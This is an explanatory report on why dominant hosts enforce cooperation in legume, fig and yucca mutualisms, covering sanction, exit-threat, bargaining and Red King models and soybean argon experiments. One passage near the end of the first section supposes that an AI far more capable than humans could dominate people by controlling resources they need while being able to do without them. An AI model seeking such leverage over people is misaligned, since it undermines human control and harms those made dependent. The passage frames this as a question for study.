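# Why the Dominant Partner Usually Enforces Cooperation in Unequal Mutualisms, and What That Implies for Humans Beside More Capable AI

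## The three partnerships and the claim that the host does the enforcing

A mutualism is a relationship between two species from which both gain on balance. The partners are often very unequal. One, the host, houses or feeds the other, the symbiont, which is usually far smaller, lives on or in the host, and shares it with many more of its kind. Much of what biologists know about how such relationships last comes from legumes and the bacteria in their roots, fig trees and fig wasps, and yuccas and yucca moths. In experiments on all three partnerships, plants gave less to symbionts that failed to benefit them, or shed the tissue in which those symbionts lived. Biologists have reported much less evidence of symbionts penalising plants, and this difference needs explaining.

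### What each side trades

Legumes such as peas and soybeans can grow in soil that is short of nitrogen because they house rhizobia, soil bacteria that turn nitrogen gas into ammonia. *Resource allocation to pea plant nodules impacted by nitrogen fixation potential* (Underwood and Poole, 2026) describes the steps in peas. The roots release compounds called flavonoids, and compatible bacteria respond with signalling molecules that make the root hairs curl and trap the bacteria. A swelling called a nodule then forms around them. Inside it, the bacteria change into a specialised form and supply ammonia in exchange for carbon from the plant, mostly as small organic acids. The bacteria benefit by multiplying to high densities and returning to the soil when the nodule ages and breaks down. Because a strain enters the root before it has fixed any nitrogen, one that will never fix any may be just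 as good at getting in.

A fig is a hollow ball lined with tiny flowers. A female wasp crawls in through a narrow entrance, lays eggs in some of the flowers and brings pollen from the fig where she was born. A flower that receives an egg feeds one larva, while a pollinated flower without an egg can become a seed. Her daughters then carry pollen to other figs. Pollination takes more work in some species than in others. According to *Extremely high proportions of male flowers and geographic variation in floral ratios*, about a third of fig species have passive pollinators, which get dusted with pollen on their way out. Active pollinators use their forelegs to load pollen from the anthers into pockets on the thorax, then place it on the stigmas while they lay. The tree and the wasp have a conflict even when every wasp pollinates, since a flower that raises a wasp makes no seed. They also conflict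 over the sex of the wasps. *Selective resource allocation may promote a sex ratio in pollinator fig wasps* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2016) points out that the tree gains from daughters, which disperse its pollen, while the mother often does better with a higher proportion of sons.

Darwin called the yucca's pollination by moths "the most wonderful case of fertilisation ever published" (Smith and Leebens-Mack 2023, *150 Years of Coevolution Research*). The female moth has tentacle-like mouthparts, which other insects lack, and can gather up to 10,000 pollen grains with them. In most of the pollinating species she pierces the ovary of a yucca flower, lays eggs in it, and then puts pollen on the stigma. The larvae hatch within about a week and eat some of the developing seeds, typically 5 to 30 per cent of the crop, though some fruits lose none and a few studies have found losses as high as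 90 per cent. Neither partner can reproduce sexually without the other. Jadeja and Tenhumberg (2017), in *Phytophagous insect oviposition shifts in response to probability of flower abortion*, report that the plant keeps an average of under 15 per cent of its flowers as fruit. When it sheds a flower, which botanists call abscission, every moth egg inside dies.

### Why a free rider should win

Several strains of rhizobia can occupy one root system, several wasps can enter one fig, and several moths can lay eggs in one flower. They are often unrelated, and they compete with each other. In *Host sanctions and the legume-rhizobium mutualism* (2003), Kiers, Rousseau and colleagues asked why a symbiont would use its own resources to help its host when the benefit also goes to its competitors on the same host.

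As an example with made-up numbers, suppose ten unrelated strains share a plant equally. Fixing nitrogen uses 1 unit of a strain's own growth and leads the plant to produce 5 units of extra carbon, which it spreads evenly over all ten. If all ten strains fix, each receives 5 units, gives up 1, and ends up 4 ahead. If one strain stops fixing while the other nine carry on, it receives 4.5 units and gives up nothing. It therefore out-reproduces the rest, its descendants make up more of the next generation, and the same reasoning applies again until no strain fixes. In general, when n strains share equally, a strain that gives up c to produce a total return of b gains from fixing only when b/n is greater than c. Denison, Ratcliff and colleagues (2007), in *Explaining the persistence of less-mutualistic rhizobia despite legume host sanctions*, call this a potential tragedy of the commons, in which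 each user has reason to overuse a shared resource.

West, Kiers and colleagues (2002), in *Sanctions and mutualism stability*, modelled two simple explanations for why bacteria help their host plants, and argued against both. One is that helpful bacteria feed their relatives in the nearby soil through what the roots leak. The other is that a bigger plant has more to give all its bacteria.

Some yucca moths cheat. Smith and Leebens-Mack describe two species, *Tegeticula corruptrix* and *Tegeticula intermedia*, that have lost their tentacles, no longer pollinate, and lay their eggs in fruit from flowers that other moths pollinated. Plants may cheat too. Some *Yucca baccata* plants have very long pistils with few viable ovules near the middle, where the moths usually lay, so the plant is pollinated but feeds fewer larvae. It is unclear whether this benefits the plants, because they make nearly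 50 per cent fewer ovules overall. Still, one molecular-clock estimate puts the origin of active pollination by yucca moths at about 35.6 million years ago, which suggests that cheating has been kept in check.

### Sanctions, partner choice and feedback

A host sanction is a host's response, after the exchange has begun, that lowers the reproduction of less cooperative symbionts. A pea plant that hosts both a good and a poor strain of bacteria supplies less carbon to the poor strain's nodules, which stay smaller and hold fewer bacteria. Not every host responds this way. *Fig abscission as a defense mechanism of Ficus trees against parasitism* reports that some fig species shed unpollinated figs, but that in *Ficus microcarpa* cheating wasps do not raise the rate of shedding.

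Partner choice means selecting a better partner before any exchange takes place. In *Hosts winnow symbionts with multiple layers of absolute and conditional discrimination mechanisms* (2023), Montoya, Wendlandt and colleagues gave a small wild legume, *Acmispon wrangelianus*, all 28 possible pairs of eight bacterial strains that ranged from useless to very helpful. Fluorescent markers showed which strain had founded each nodule. The more helpful strain of a pair tended to found more of the nodules, and the plants also favoured better strains after nodules had formed. Montoya and colleagues describe the result as a series of sieves.

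Before forming nodules, peas appear not to screen out rhizobia that can't fix nitrogen. *Policing the legume-Rhizobium symbiosis* reports that pea plants formed nodules equally with a strain and with a mutant made from it that differed only in being unable to fix nitrogen. This result may be due as much to the mutant's similarity to its parent as to peas themselves. Montoya and colleagues note that partner choice often fails when hosts meet near-identical mutants, or strains with which they share no evolutionary history.

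In partner fidelity feedback, the partners' fortunes are tied together, so the harm or benefit one does to the other automatically comes back to it, without any response to cheating. *Spatial self-organization favors heterotypic cooperation over cheating* gives the example of mitochondria, the energy-producing bodies inside animal and plant cells. They pass from parent cell to daughter cell, so a line of mitochondria that ruins its cell also ruins itself. In the plant and fungus model of *A simple plant–mycorrhizal fungal resource trade co‐evolution model explains mutualism stability*, feedback alone could keep the mutualism stable.

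Authors use these terms differently. *Acknowledging selection at sub-organismal levels resolves controversy on pro-cooperation mechanisms* describes an influential framework, by Sachs and colleagues, that treats host sanctions as a form of partner choice because both involve a host favouring cooperators. Separating them is more useful here, since a host that cannot tell good symbionts from bad when they enter may still be able to respond to what they deliver afterwards. Sanctions are harder to distinguish from feedback, and biologists disagree about whether plants evolved these responses to deal with cheaters or already had them for other reasons.

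### What "dominant" has to mean

The claim that the dominant partner enforces cooperation is empty if "dominant" just means "the one that enforces". The definition must therefore not depend on who punishes whom. From here on, a partner is dominant if it controls a resource the other needs and can replace the other with little loss to itself.

Body size is a poor substitute for either part. Hosts are usually much bigger, but size matters only because of what it gives them, such as walls around the symbiont or a store of sugar. Control of the resource matters more. *The role of exploitation in the establishment of mutualistic microbial symbioses* (Sørensen, Lowe and colleagues, 2019) discusses corals, which keep single-celled algae inside their own membranes. The algae hand over about 95 per cent of what they make by photosynthesis, and the coral keeps them short of nitrogen. The algal population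 doubles every 3 days when living free and every 70 to 100 days inside the coral.

But a host can control the supplies and still be the more dependent partner. Sørensen and colleagues also describe *Paramecium bursaria*, a single-celled organism that houses green algae. It regulates how many algae it carries and can digest them, and the algae grow faster outside it at every light level. In some strains, though, the *Paramecium* cannot live without algae, while the algae can live without it.

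Having many partners helps a host replace any one of them, but only if the others are worth having. Underwood and Poole found that bacteria that fixed little nitrogen could escape sanctions when they occupied most of a pea plant's nodules. The plant then had few good alternatives, despite having many partners.

Replaceability also depends on whether one asks about an individual or a whole species. A yucca can do without any particular moth, but it cannot set seed without yucca moths. In these partnerships, the individual host dominates the individual symbiont because it can cut off one nodule, fig or flower and carry on with the others, whereas the larvae inside a shed flower have nowhere else to go. The yucca loses especially little by doing this, because it has to drop most of its flowers anyway, and dropping the badly pollinated ones mostly just changes which flowers it loses.

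### Slower, worse informed and still enforcing

The 2024 review *Asymmetric and uncertain interactions within mutualisms*, by Wang, Shi and colleagues, sorts the inequalities between hosts and symbionts into those of payoff or power, speed of evolution, and information. Only the first clearly favours the host.

The argument for the host's power is that a host draws benefits from many symbionts, while each symbiont draws all of its benefits from one host, so the symbionts compete with each other for what the host controls. The fig *Ficus racemosa* manages that competition through how long each fig stays open. A fig can stay open for up to a week if no wasp or only one enters, but it closes if several enter within a few hours. In an experiment, when researchers put several wasps in together, figs with more seeds also had more wasp offspring. When they put the wasps in one after another, figs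 with more wasps had fewer seeds. *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects* concludes from the unequal payoffs that the host can in principle "always set the rules of the game". "Always" is too strong, because a pea plant can be stuck with mostly poor nodules.

Shorter generations ought to favour the symbiont. Pollinating insects often have several generations a year. A yucca rosette, by contrast, typically grows for several years before it flowers once and dies, according to *Presence of fruits decreases probability of retaining flowers*. In an arms race, the side with more generations has more chances to evolve a useful trait, and biologists call the resulting advantage the Red Queen effect. Some models produce the reverse, a Red King effect, in which the slower-evolving species gets the larger share of the benefits. Wang and colleagues think that either can occur and that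 ecological conditions may shift a partnership from one to the other.

The host also lacks information about its partner. Whether a wasp carries pollen is settled before she enters the fig, and the tree cannot check. If a pollinating wasp and a cheating wasp share a fig, the tree tends to keep the whole fig, and the cheater's offspring survive. The wasp faces uncertainty too, because trees keep some unpollinated figs and shed some pollinated ones. Her own conduct therefore doesn't determine whether her brood survives.

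The host can probably enforce cooperation despite being slower and worse informed because it doesn't need to identify cheaters. Wang and colleagues describe a rule under which the host puts more into whatever yields a net gain and less into whatever doesn't, regardless of which symbiont was responsible. A plant following that rule reacts to missing nitrogen or missing pollen. A new kind of cheater may arise every season, but the same response still works as long as the cheating causes a shortfall in one nodule or one fig. The response is coarse, as the shared fig shows. This explanation remains partly conjecture, because Wang and colleagues knew of no experiment that had tested how the three inequalities act together.

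The smaller partner may still have some power. Akçay and Simms, in *Negotiation, Sanctions, and Context Dependency in the Legume-Rhizobium Mutualism*, model the outcome as a biochemical negotiation between the plant and its nodules, which requires the nodules to have something to bargain with. One question, then, is what power the weaker partner ever has and where it comes from. Another is what happens when humans are the weaker partner. The test for dominance isn't limited to particular species, so an AI system far more capable than humans could meet it by controlling something people need while being able to do without any particular person, or without people altogether. The consequences for humans would depend partly on how well a pattern found in roots, figs and flowers applies to people and AI.

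## Models of who can punish whom

Biologists use mathematical models to work out when an unequal partnership can stay cooperative. The modeller specifies what each side gives the other and how each can respond, then asks which behaviour natural selection would favour. A model can show that certain conditions are enough to keep a partnership cooperative, but not that real roots and flowers meet them, and several of the models below produce cooperation from quite different assumptions. The models differ most in what the weaker party can do. In the earliest it can only help or stop helping, while in later ones it can leave or hold out for better terms.

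### Sharing the benefit is not enough

West and colleagues argued that the extra carbon a bigger plant can supply doesn't explain why rhizobia fix nitrogen, because all the plant's nodules share that carbon, including those that fix no nitrogen.

In a made-up example, a plant has 100 equal nodules, each housing a different strain. Each nodule receives 1 unit of carbon and supplies 1 per cent of the plant's nitrogen. Fixing nitrogen uses 0.2 units, leaving 0.8 for the bacteria's growth. The plant's carbon supply rises and falls in proportion to its nitrogen. If one nodule stops fixing, the plant loses about 1 per cent of its nitrogen, and each nodule's carbon falls by about 1 per cent, to 0.99 units. The nodule that stopped fixing can use all of this for growth, which rises from 0.8 to 0.99, while growth in the other 99 falls from 0.8 to about 0.79. Shared benefits alone would make fixing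 worthwhile only if it used less than 0.01 units of a nodule's carbon, a twentieth of the amount assumed here.

A strain that held 30 of the 100 nodules would do better to fix nitrogen, because it would lose 30 per cent of its carbon and save only 20 per cent by stopping in all of them. Shared benefits can therefore support cooperation when one strain has most of a root system to itself. They fail to do so when many unrelated strains live on the same plant, as is usual for legumes.

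Now suppose that the plant withholds a fraction s of the carbon from any nodule that stops fixing. With n nodules and a cost of fixing c, a nodule does better to fix when

1 − c > (1 − s)(1 − 1/n)

With c at 0.2 and n at 100, s has to exceed about 0.19. Taking away slightly more carbon than the nodule saves by not fixing nitrogen is enough. The plant could cut off the nodule's whole supply, whereas one nodule can reduce the plant's nitrogen by only about 1 per cent.

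Retaliation would also benefit nodules that took no part in it. If one nodule held back nitrogen until the plant supplied more carbon to its roots in general, the other 99 would share the extra carbon while the first bore the whole burden. Punishing the plant would therefore have the same free-rider problem as fixing nitrogen.

In a companion model, West and colleagues showed that a plant can gain by giving less carbon to nodules that fix less nitrogen, so natural selection can favour plants that do this. In the example, the plant was giving the defecting nodule a unit of carbon and getting nothing back. If the plant moves that unit to the other nodules and they can use it, it recovers most of the lost nitrogen. By the same reasoning, a plant should keep feeding a mediocre nodule if the carbon would bring in even less nitrogen elsewhere. West and colleagues concluded from the two models that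 rhizobia are likely to evolve appreciable levels of nitrogen fixation only in response to plant sanctions. Weyl and colleagues later used a model from the economic theory of contracts to examine whether plants evolved this response in order to make rhizobia fix nitrogen.

According to *How do less‐expensive nitrogen alternatives affect legume sanctions on rhizobia?*, West and colleagues' models predict that soil nitrogen should have a negligible effect on how nitrogen fixation evolves. That prediction assumes that plants with access to soil nitrogen consistently sanction even moderately poor rhizobial strains, which researchers have not widely reported.

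The size of the penalty, s, may also vary. Underwood and Poole divided the roots of pea plants and found that the carbon a nodule receives depends on how it compares with nodules across the whole root system. Under a rule like that, s falls as poor strains fill more of the nodules, so cheaters face the smallest penalty on the plants where they are most common.

### The threat of leaving

A plant can punish a nodule because the plant controls the carbon supply. Some victims of cheating have nothing to withhold and can only leave. *From parasitism to mutualism* (Johnstone and Bshary, 2002) models a relationship in which only one party can exploit the other, and the victim can't retaliate but can leave. Johnstone and Bshary had in mind cleaner fish, which eat parasites off larger fish but can also bite healthy tissue.

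Johnstone and Bshary (2008), in *Mutualism, market effects and partner control*, extended the model and set out its payoffs. Both parties gain from the time they spend together, quickly at first and then more slowly. After time t, each has gained 1 − e^(−t/k), where a larger k means the gains take longer to run out. The exploiter chooses a level of exploitation, x, which reduces the victim's payoff by x per unit of time. The exploiter gains T times that amount, so T measures the temptation to cheat. The victim then chooses how long to stay.

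In the 2002 version, which covers a single encounter, the victim leaves when the benefit of staying a moment longer no longer exceeds the harm from exploitation in that moment. More exploitation therefore brings the exploiter more per moment but shortens the encounter. Solving the equations gives a stay of k(1 + 1/T) and a level of exploitation of e^(−(1 + 1/T))/k. The table gives both values for three levels of temptation, with k set to 1.

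| Temptation (T) | Exploitation (x) | Length of stay | Victim's net gain | Exploiter's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 3.0 | 0.80 | 1.02 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 2.0 | 0.59 | 1.14 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 1.5 | 0.44 | 1.45 |

In every row, a victim that can do nothing but leave still ends with a net gain. The exploiter also earns more than 1, the most it could earn by never exploiting. So in a single encounter, the threat of leaving limits exploitation but doesn't end it. A little exploitation always benefits the exploiter, because it loses only the last part of the encounter, when there was little left to gain. The figures also fit Johnstone and Bshary's general result from 2002 that exploitation is milder, and encounters last longer, when there is more to gain from cooperating or when cheating brings less relative to the damage it does.

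All this assumes that the victim can leave when it wants to. Johnstone and Bshary also considered exploiters that can hinder a victim's escape. As that ability grows, exploitation increases until the victim loses more than it gains and the mutualism becomes parasitism. If the exploiter's control passes a further threshold, the victim can't escape at all, and nothing in the model limits exploitation.

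#### Replacements

The 2008 extension put the encounter into a market, in which each party spends time looking for its next partner. Encounter rates depend on how many potential partners are free. For example, if encounters last 2 units of time and exploiters and victims are equally common, the formulas give each side about 3.2 units of searching between encounters. If victims are instead four times as common, an exploiter finds another victim in about 1.5 units, while a victim takes about 11.8 units to find another exploiter.

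A victim that can search for another partner leaves when its current rate of gain falls below its long-run average rate, including time spent searching. This may happen while the encounter is still worthwhile. Ecologists use the same rule to predict when a foraging animal should abandon a patch of food. Victims that need a long time to find another partner have a low long-run average, so they put up with more exploitation before leaving.

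Scarce exploiters have two advantages: their victims are slow to leave, and they can replace a victim quickly. In the model they exploit more, enough to shorten encounters even though victims have become more tolerant. When victims are scarce, exploitation declines, and it stops altogether if there are fewer victims than exploiters and the temptation is low enough. Victims are then already leaving sooner than the exploiters would like, and any exploitation would make them leave even sooner.

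Johnstone and Bshary also found that exploiters can benefit from harming victims even when the harm itself brings them nothing. This happens when exploiters are the rarer side. Each then does better by switching to a new partner before its current victim would leave, and harming the victim drives it away.

These results come from numerical solutions for representative values. The model assumes that benefits run out at the same rate for both parties and that a new encounter is worth as much as the previous one, however little time has passed between them. Johnstone and Bshary thought the second assumption might fail when encounters are frequent. They also thought the logic applied beyond the case they started from. A yucca that drops a fruit with too many larvae ends its relationship with those larvae. If it has many other fruits to feed, it loses less by dropping one, so it may drop fruits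 with fewer larvae.

#### An illustrative rule

The core of the exit threat fits in one line, though this version is an illustration and much simpler than the models above. Exploitation is deterred when

g < p(v − r)

Here g is what the exploiter gains by exploiting, and p is the chance that the victim ends the relationship because of it. The relationship is worth v to the exploiter, and a replacement is worth r, after subtracting what the exploiter loses in finding one. If the exploiter holds back, it keeps v. If it exploits, it gets g, and then has v with probability 1 − p or r with probability p. Comparing the expected values of these two choices gives the inequality.

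If the relationship is worth 10 to the exploiter, a replacement is worth 4 and the victim leaves half the time, the exploiter's expected loss is 3, so the threat of leaving deters any exploitation that would bring in less than 3. If a replacement is worth 9, the expected loss drops to 0.5. If a replacement is as good as the original, the exploiter loses nothing, so the threat has no effect even if the victim is certain to leave.

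Under the same rule, a legume can punish a nodule far more effectively than a nodule can punish the plant. For one of the 100 nodules, g is the 0.2 units it saves by not fixing nitrogen, and v is the 0.8 units of growth it would lose if the plant cut it off. The bacteria can't move to another plant while they are in the nodule, so r is close to zero. The nodule therefore does better by fixing if not fixing carries a more than 25 per cent chance of being cut off. If the plant underfeeds one nodule and the nodule shuts down, the plant loses 1 per cent of its nitrogen, and the other 99 nodules may be able to make up most of that. If they replace nine-tenths of it, the nodule can deter only exploitation worth less than 0.1 per cent of the plant's nitrogen, even if it is certain to shut down.

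The terms are not independent. A victim with a poor outside option is less likely to leave, which lowers p. The value of r depends on how many victims leave at once. If one leaves, the exploiter can choose among the others, but if many leave together, replacements become scarce and r falls. So parties whom an exploiter could easily replace one at a time may still have an effective threat as a group if they can act together, though bacteria in separate nodules have no obvious way to do so.

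### When both sides control the exchange

In West and colleagues' models, the plant alone controls how much carbon each nodule gets. Akçay and Simms thought this unlikely to last, because selection would favour any rhizobia that could influence the supply. Their model gives both sides some control. The negotiation in it is a rule for how flows of carbon and nitrogen change, and it requires no foresight from plants or bacteria.

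The model has one plant with two nodules, each holding a single strain. The flows between the plant and a nodule fluctuate slightly at random. A change persists if it makes both partners grow faster and is reversed if it makes both grow more slowly. If one gains and the other loses, the loser stops the exchange, and neither gets anything from the other until one of them gives way.

Each side holds out until what it could win equals what the stoppage costs it. Consider a change that would raise the plant's growth from P to P′ and lower the nodule's from N to N′. Let P₀ be the growth the plant can manage with its other nodule alone, which is its outside option. The share of the period for which each side holds out is then:

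- for the plant, (P′ − P)/(P′ − P₀)
- for the nodule, (N − N′)/N

The nodule's formula has no outside option because Akçay and Simms assumed that a nodule can't grow without the plant's carbon. Suppose the change raises the plant's growth from 10 to 11 and lowers the nodule's from 5 to 4.5. The nodule's share is 0.1. If the plant has no other source of nitrogen, the plant's share is 1/11, or about 0.09, so it gives way first and the old flows return. If the plant's other nodule could support a growth of 8 by itself, the plant's share is 1/3 and it gets the better terms.

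Strains also differ in how long they hold out, which Akçay and Simms represented with a trait, written here as h, that multiplies the nodule's share. With h at 4, the nodule in the example has a share of 0.4 and outlasts even a plant with a good alternative. Strains with a high h are less cooperative, since they get more carbon for the nitrogen they supply. Over many rounds, the flows settle where they maximize (P − P₀) × N^h for the given outside option. With one nodule and h at 1, this is the product of the two growth rates, and maximizing it gives what economists call the Nash bargaining solution.

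#### The plant depends on its other nodules

The plant's power over an uncooperative nodule now depends on its other nodule. Akçay and Simms first assumed that when exchange with one nodule stops, the plant carries on as before with the other. In that case the nodule that holds out longer always grows faster, so sanctions fail. A nodule that demands more carbon for its nitrogen also weakens the plant's bargaining position with the other nodule, because a plant that gives up a lot of carbon for half its nitrogen has a poorer outside option.

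The result changes if, during a stoppage, the plant can send some of the carbon it is withholding to the other nodule, which temporarily fixes more nitrogen in return. Akçay and Simms compare strains that increase their output this way to substitute workers hired during a strike. If the strains that give way easily can also increase their output most, the plant can drive down the growth of the uncooperative nodule. Otherwise sanctions don't work. Differences in the mix of strains might therefore explain why only some experiments have found sanctions.

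A plant can even do worse with two different strains than with either one alone. This happens when one strain holds out for long and can increase its output a lot, while the other has neither trait. The first strain takes advantage of the second being a poor substitute. Simple market reasoning would not predict this, since a buyer with more choice should do no worse. Akçay and Simms suggest this may explain why, in one experiment, the legume *Medicago truncatula* sometimes did worse with two strains than with either alone.

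#### Sanctions can work on each plant and fail in the population

The model's most surprising result is that the more cooperative strain can die out even when sanctions reward it on every plant where the two strains meet. The numbers in the table are made up, but their order matches the model's. Each entry is the reproductive success of the strain on the left when it shares a plant with the strain at the top.

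| | With a cooperative strain | With a less cooperative strain |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative strain | 1 | 3 |
| Less cooperative strain | 2 | 4 |

When a cooperative strain shares a plant with a less cooperative one, the cooperative strain gets 3 and the other gets 2, so the sanction works. But where nearly every strain is cooperative, a cooperative strain usually shares its plant with another cooperative strain and gets 1. A rare less cooperative strain gets 2, so it spreads. Once less cooperative strains are common, they get 4, and a rare cooperative strain gets only 3. Cooperative strains do badly together because each gives the plant a good alternative to the other, which strengthens the plant's position against both.

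Akçay and Simms then added partner fidelity feedback by making a nodule's reproduction depend partly on how well the whole plant grows. As in West and colleagues' model, feedback alone does not favour a nodule that accepts less carbon, because all the nodules share the benefit. Feedback does strongly favour strains that increase their output during a stoppage, because they help the plant grow and, in this model, the extra output does not directly reduce their own reproduction. If the same strains also give way more easily, cooperative strains can persist once the feedback is strong enough. In this version, the plant's sanctions are more a side effect than the cause of that persistence.

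West and colleagues concluded that nitrogen fixation by rhizobia depends on the plant's sanctions, while Akçay and Simms concluded that sanctions alone are insufficient. They differ largely over whether the bacteria have any control over the exchange. In 2011 biologists knew much less about how rhizobia might exert control than about how plants do. Akçay and Simms suggested the cycling of amino acids between plant and bacteria as one possibility, which no one had yet tested. Their evidence was indirect, namely that joint control would explain findings that complete plant control would not.

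Adding nitrogen to the soil is one way to tell the models apart. In the negotiation model, a plant that takes up more nitrogen from the soil has a stronger bargaining position against its nodules. That increases the advantage of holding out, so fertiliser should favour less cooperative strains. West and colleagues' models predict almost no effect. Akçay and Simms cite a study of a prairie grass in which less beneficial fungi took over the roots after researchers added fertiliser, but they had no conclusive data for rhizobia.

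The model has only two nodules, so each provides half of the plant's supply. With 100 nodules, the plant would risk little by holding out against one of them, but it would also gain little by winning. Both quantities shrink together in the formula, so having many nodules doesn't by itself give the plant an advantage. The plant is in a stronger position when the other nodules can make up for the missing one.

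### Fast and slow evolution

Legumes and their bacteria evolve at very different speeds. Plants usually have one generation a year, while bacteria can divide every few hours (*Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula*). In *The Red King effect*, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003) asked whether the Red Queen effect also determines which species gets more of a mutualism's benefits.

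Bergstrom and Lachmann found that the slower-evolving species is likely to gain a disproportionate share of the benefits. Population structure, in which individuals interact mostly with a limited set of others, increases this advantage. In a book chapter from the same year, they explained the advantage as a form of commitment. A slowly evolving species effectively can't adjust to its partner, so the partner adjusts to it.

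In the kind of game behind these results, two species both benefit if at least one of them provides a shared good. Each does best when the other provides it, but does better providing it than going without. Either species can end up providing the good while the other freeloads, and both outcomes are stable. Which one they reach depends on how generous each species is at the start and how fast each evolves.

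In the extreme case, one species evolves so fast that the other hardly changes in the meantime. If most of the slow species is selfish at the start, the fast species soon evolves to be generous, because that is its best response, and selection then keeps the slow species selfish. The fast species instead evolves to be selfish if most of the slow species starts out generous, and the slow species ends up contributing more. Slow evolution keeps a species doing what it already does, so it helps only if enough of its members are already selfish.

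How selfish a species must be at the start to end up as the freeloader depends on the payoffs. In the two-player version, contributing and freeloading do equally well when the proportion of generous individuals is 1 − c/(2b − c), where b is the benefit and c is the total cost. With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, this threshold is 0.8. If every starting proportion is equally likely, the slow species then becomes the freeloader 80 per cent of the time in the extreme case, which is a Red King effect. With a benefit of 1.2, the threshold drops to about 0.29 and the fast species usually becomes the freeloader, which is a Red Queen effect.

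*The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects*, by Gao, Li and Wang, added several kinds of inequality to a version with many players. When one species evolved at an eighth of the other's speed and everything else was equal, the faster species got the larger share. Gao, Li and Wang then added a reward for cooperating that increased with the number of cooperators. Above a certain size, the reward shifted the advantage to the slower species. Larger rewards increased that advantage, and in this otherwise equal setting they never shifted it back to the faster species.

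The number of partners also affects which species gets the larger share. In one set of simulations, when a slowly evolving host deals with many fast-evolving symbionts and each symbiont deals with one host, the host gets more. When symbionts also have several hosts, as fungi that connect the roots of many plants do, the symbionts can get more instead. Even when both species evolve at the same speed, the one with fewer participants in each interaction gets more. Unequal rewards can shift the result in favor of either species.

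Gao, Li and Wang suggested that such differences could explain why the faster partner seems to be in charge in some mutualisms, such as grasses with fungi living inside them, and the slower partner in others, such as lichens. They were interpreting existing cases and did not test the idea against measured payoffs. In each of the model's two stable outcomes, one whole species has stopped contributing, which is odd for a theory of mutualism, and the "share" is an average over the possible starting points. Real legumes and rhizobia both keep contributing. Plants can also adjust their supply within a season, much faster than they evolve, so they aren't stuck with their starting behaviour as these models require. The Red King effect therefore supports the claim that slow evolution need not be a handicap better than it explains why hosts do the punishing.

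### How choosing good partners can undermine itself

In most of these models, sanctions or choice work because some symbionts are worse than others. *Cheating can stabilize cooperation in mutualisms* (Foster and Kokko, 2006) examines what happens to choice when it succeeds. Earlier work had treated the evolution of symbiont cooperation and host choice separately, but the paper's model lets both evolve together.

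In this model, a host has two traits: how much aid it gives its symbionts, and how strongly it favours the more cooperative ones. The second trait, called choice, covers both turning poor symbionts away and giving them less, so it includes what this report calls sanctions. A symbiont has one trait, its level of cooperation, b, from 0 to 1. Many unrelated strains share each host, because choice would have no evolutionary effect on symbionts that were all one clone. When a host's strength of choice is c, a symbiont's share of its aid is proportional to e^(bc). All symbionts get the same share when c is zero, and more of the aid goes to the most cooperative as c increases.

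Choosing lowers the host's fitness directly, by an amount that grows with c, and can also lower it indirectly by reducing the total number of symbionts. The benefit is a more cooperative set of symbionts, and its size depends on how much they vary. In Foster and Kokko's formula, a small increase in c raises the average cooperation that the host receives at a rate equal to the variance in cooperation among its symbionts. If half of them cooperate fully and half not at all, the variance is 0.25. If 99 per cent cooperate fully and the rest not at all, it is about 0.01, so the same increase in c raises average cooperation by only about one twenty-fifth as much, while choosing lowers the host's fitness as much as before.

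Foster and Kokko simulated up to 2,000 generations, starting with symbionts that varied in how much they cooperated and hosts that chose among them to some degree. At first, choice spread and the symbionts became more cooperative. Once the variation ran out, hosts that didn't choose did better, so choice declined. Symbionts that didn't cooperate could then spread, and eventually the hosts stopped cooperating too.

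A steady supply of cheaters prevented this. In the simulations, some symbionts arrived in each generation from a source population with the original mix of cooperative and uncooperative types. When about 1 in 100,000 symbionts were immigrants, cooperation collapsed. At 1 in 10,000 it went through repeated cycles, and at 1 in 100 it was stable. Mutation had the same effect. In one run, a tenth of the symbionts at each level of cooperation dropped to the next level down in every generation, and both choice and cooperation persisted. New variation among the hosts stabilised the mutualism only if very choosy hosts kept arriving, and Foster and Kokko knew of no biological reason why they would.

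Denison and colleagues asked why, if sanctions by legumes solve the problem of cheating, they haven't made cheaters less frequent. One possible answer, from Foster and Kokko's model, is that cheaters keep arising by mutation or arriving from elsewhere, and their presence makes it worthwhile for plants to go on sanctioning. Another, from Akçay and Simms's model, is that cheaters persist because sanctions were never enough to remove them. Both explanations are compatible with finding sanctions and cheaters on the same root system, so we can't choose between them from that observation alone.

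Foster and Kokko's result depends on choosing between partners appreciably reducing the chooser's fitness. A yucca loses little by shedding badly pollinated flowers, so it could keep doing so even if cheating moths became rare. For legumes, the relevant quantities are how much fitness a plant loses by responding to poor nodules and how quickly new cheaters enter the soil population. Foster and Kokko varied both across a range of values to see where cooperation was stable, but this does not establish where real legumes fall in that range.

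## Legume experiments on bacteria that stop fixing nitrogen

Most of these models need a host that gives less to a poor symbiont. The simplest way to look for this in a legume is to grow a good strain and a poor strain on the same plant and count the bacteria in each strain's nodules. But a lower count for the poor strain doesn't show that the plant caused the difference. Strains from the soil differ in many genes, and a strain that fixes little nitrogen may also happen to multiply slowly inside nodules.

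### One strain in two atmospheres

Kiers and colleagues avoided this problem in 2003 by using a single strain that normally fixed nitrogen well on soybeans. For some of the bacteria, they replaced the air with a mixture of oxygen and argon, an inert gas. These bacteria had almost no nitrogen gas available and fixed only about 1 per cent of their usual amount. The bacteria in argon and in air were genetically the same, so a difference between strains could not explain a difference in their numbers.

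The experiments replaced the nitrogen in the air with argon around whole plants, half root systems and individual nodules. A plant with all its roots in argon is short of nitrogen, grows poorly and has less carbon for every nodule, so a low bacterial count there might only reflect a weak plant. The smaller-scale tests address this problem because the two halves of a split root system share one shoot, and losing the nitrogen from a single nodule barely affects the plant's growth. Across the three scales, preventing the bacteria from fixing nitrogen cut their reproductive success by about 50 per cent.

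Kiers and colleagues suspected that the plants were limiting oxygen. Rhizobia need oxygen to get energy from the plant's carbon, but too much damages nitrogenase, the enzyme that fixes nitrogen. A layer of tightly packed cells around the nodule's interior restricts the flow of oxygen, and legumes can change how permeable it is. Inside, a red protein called leghaemoglobin carries oxygen to the bacteria. Its colour depends on how much oxygen it is carrying, so researchers can use light to monitor oxygen in an intact nodule. These measurements pointed to a lower oxygen supply in the soybean nodules that had stopped fixing nitrogen. According to *Host-imposed control mechanisms in legume–rhizobia symbiosis* (Porter, Dupin and colleagues, 2024), it remains unclear whether the lower supply caused the fall in the bacteria's reproduction.

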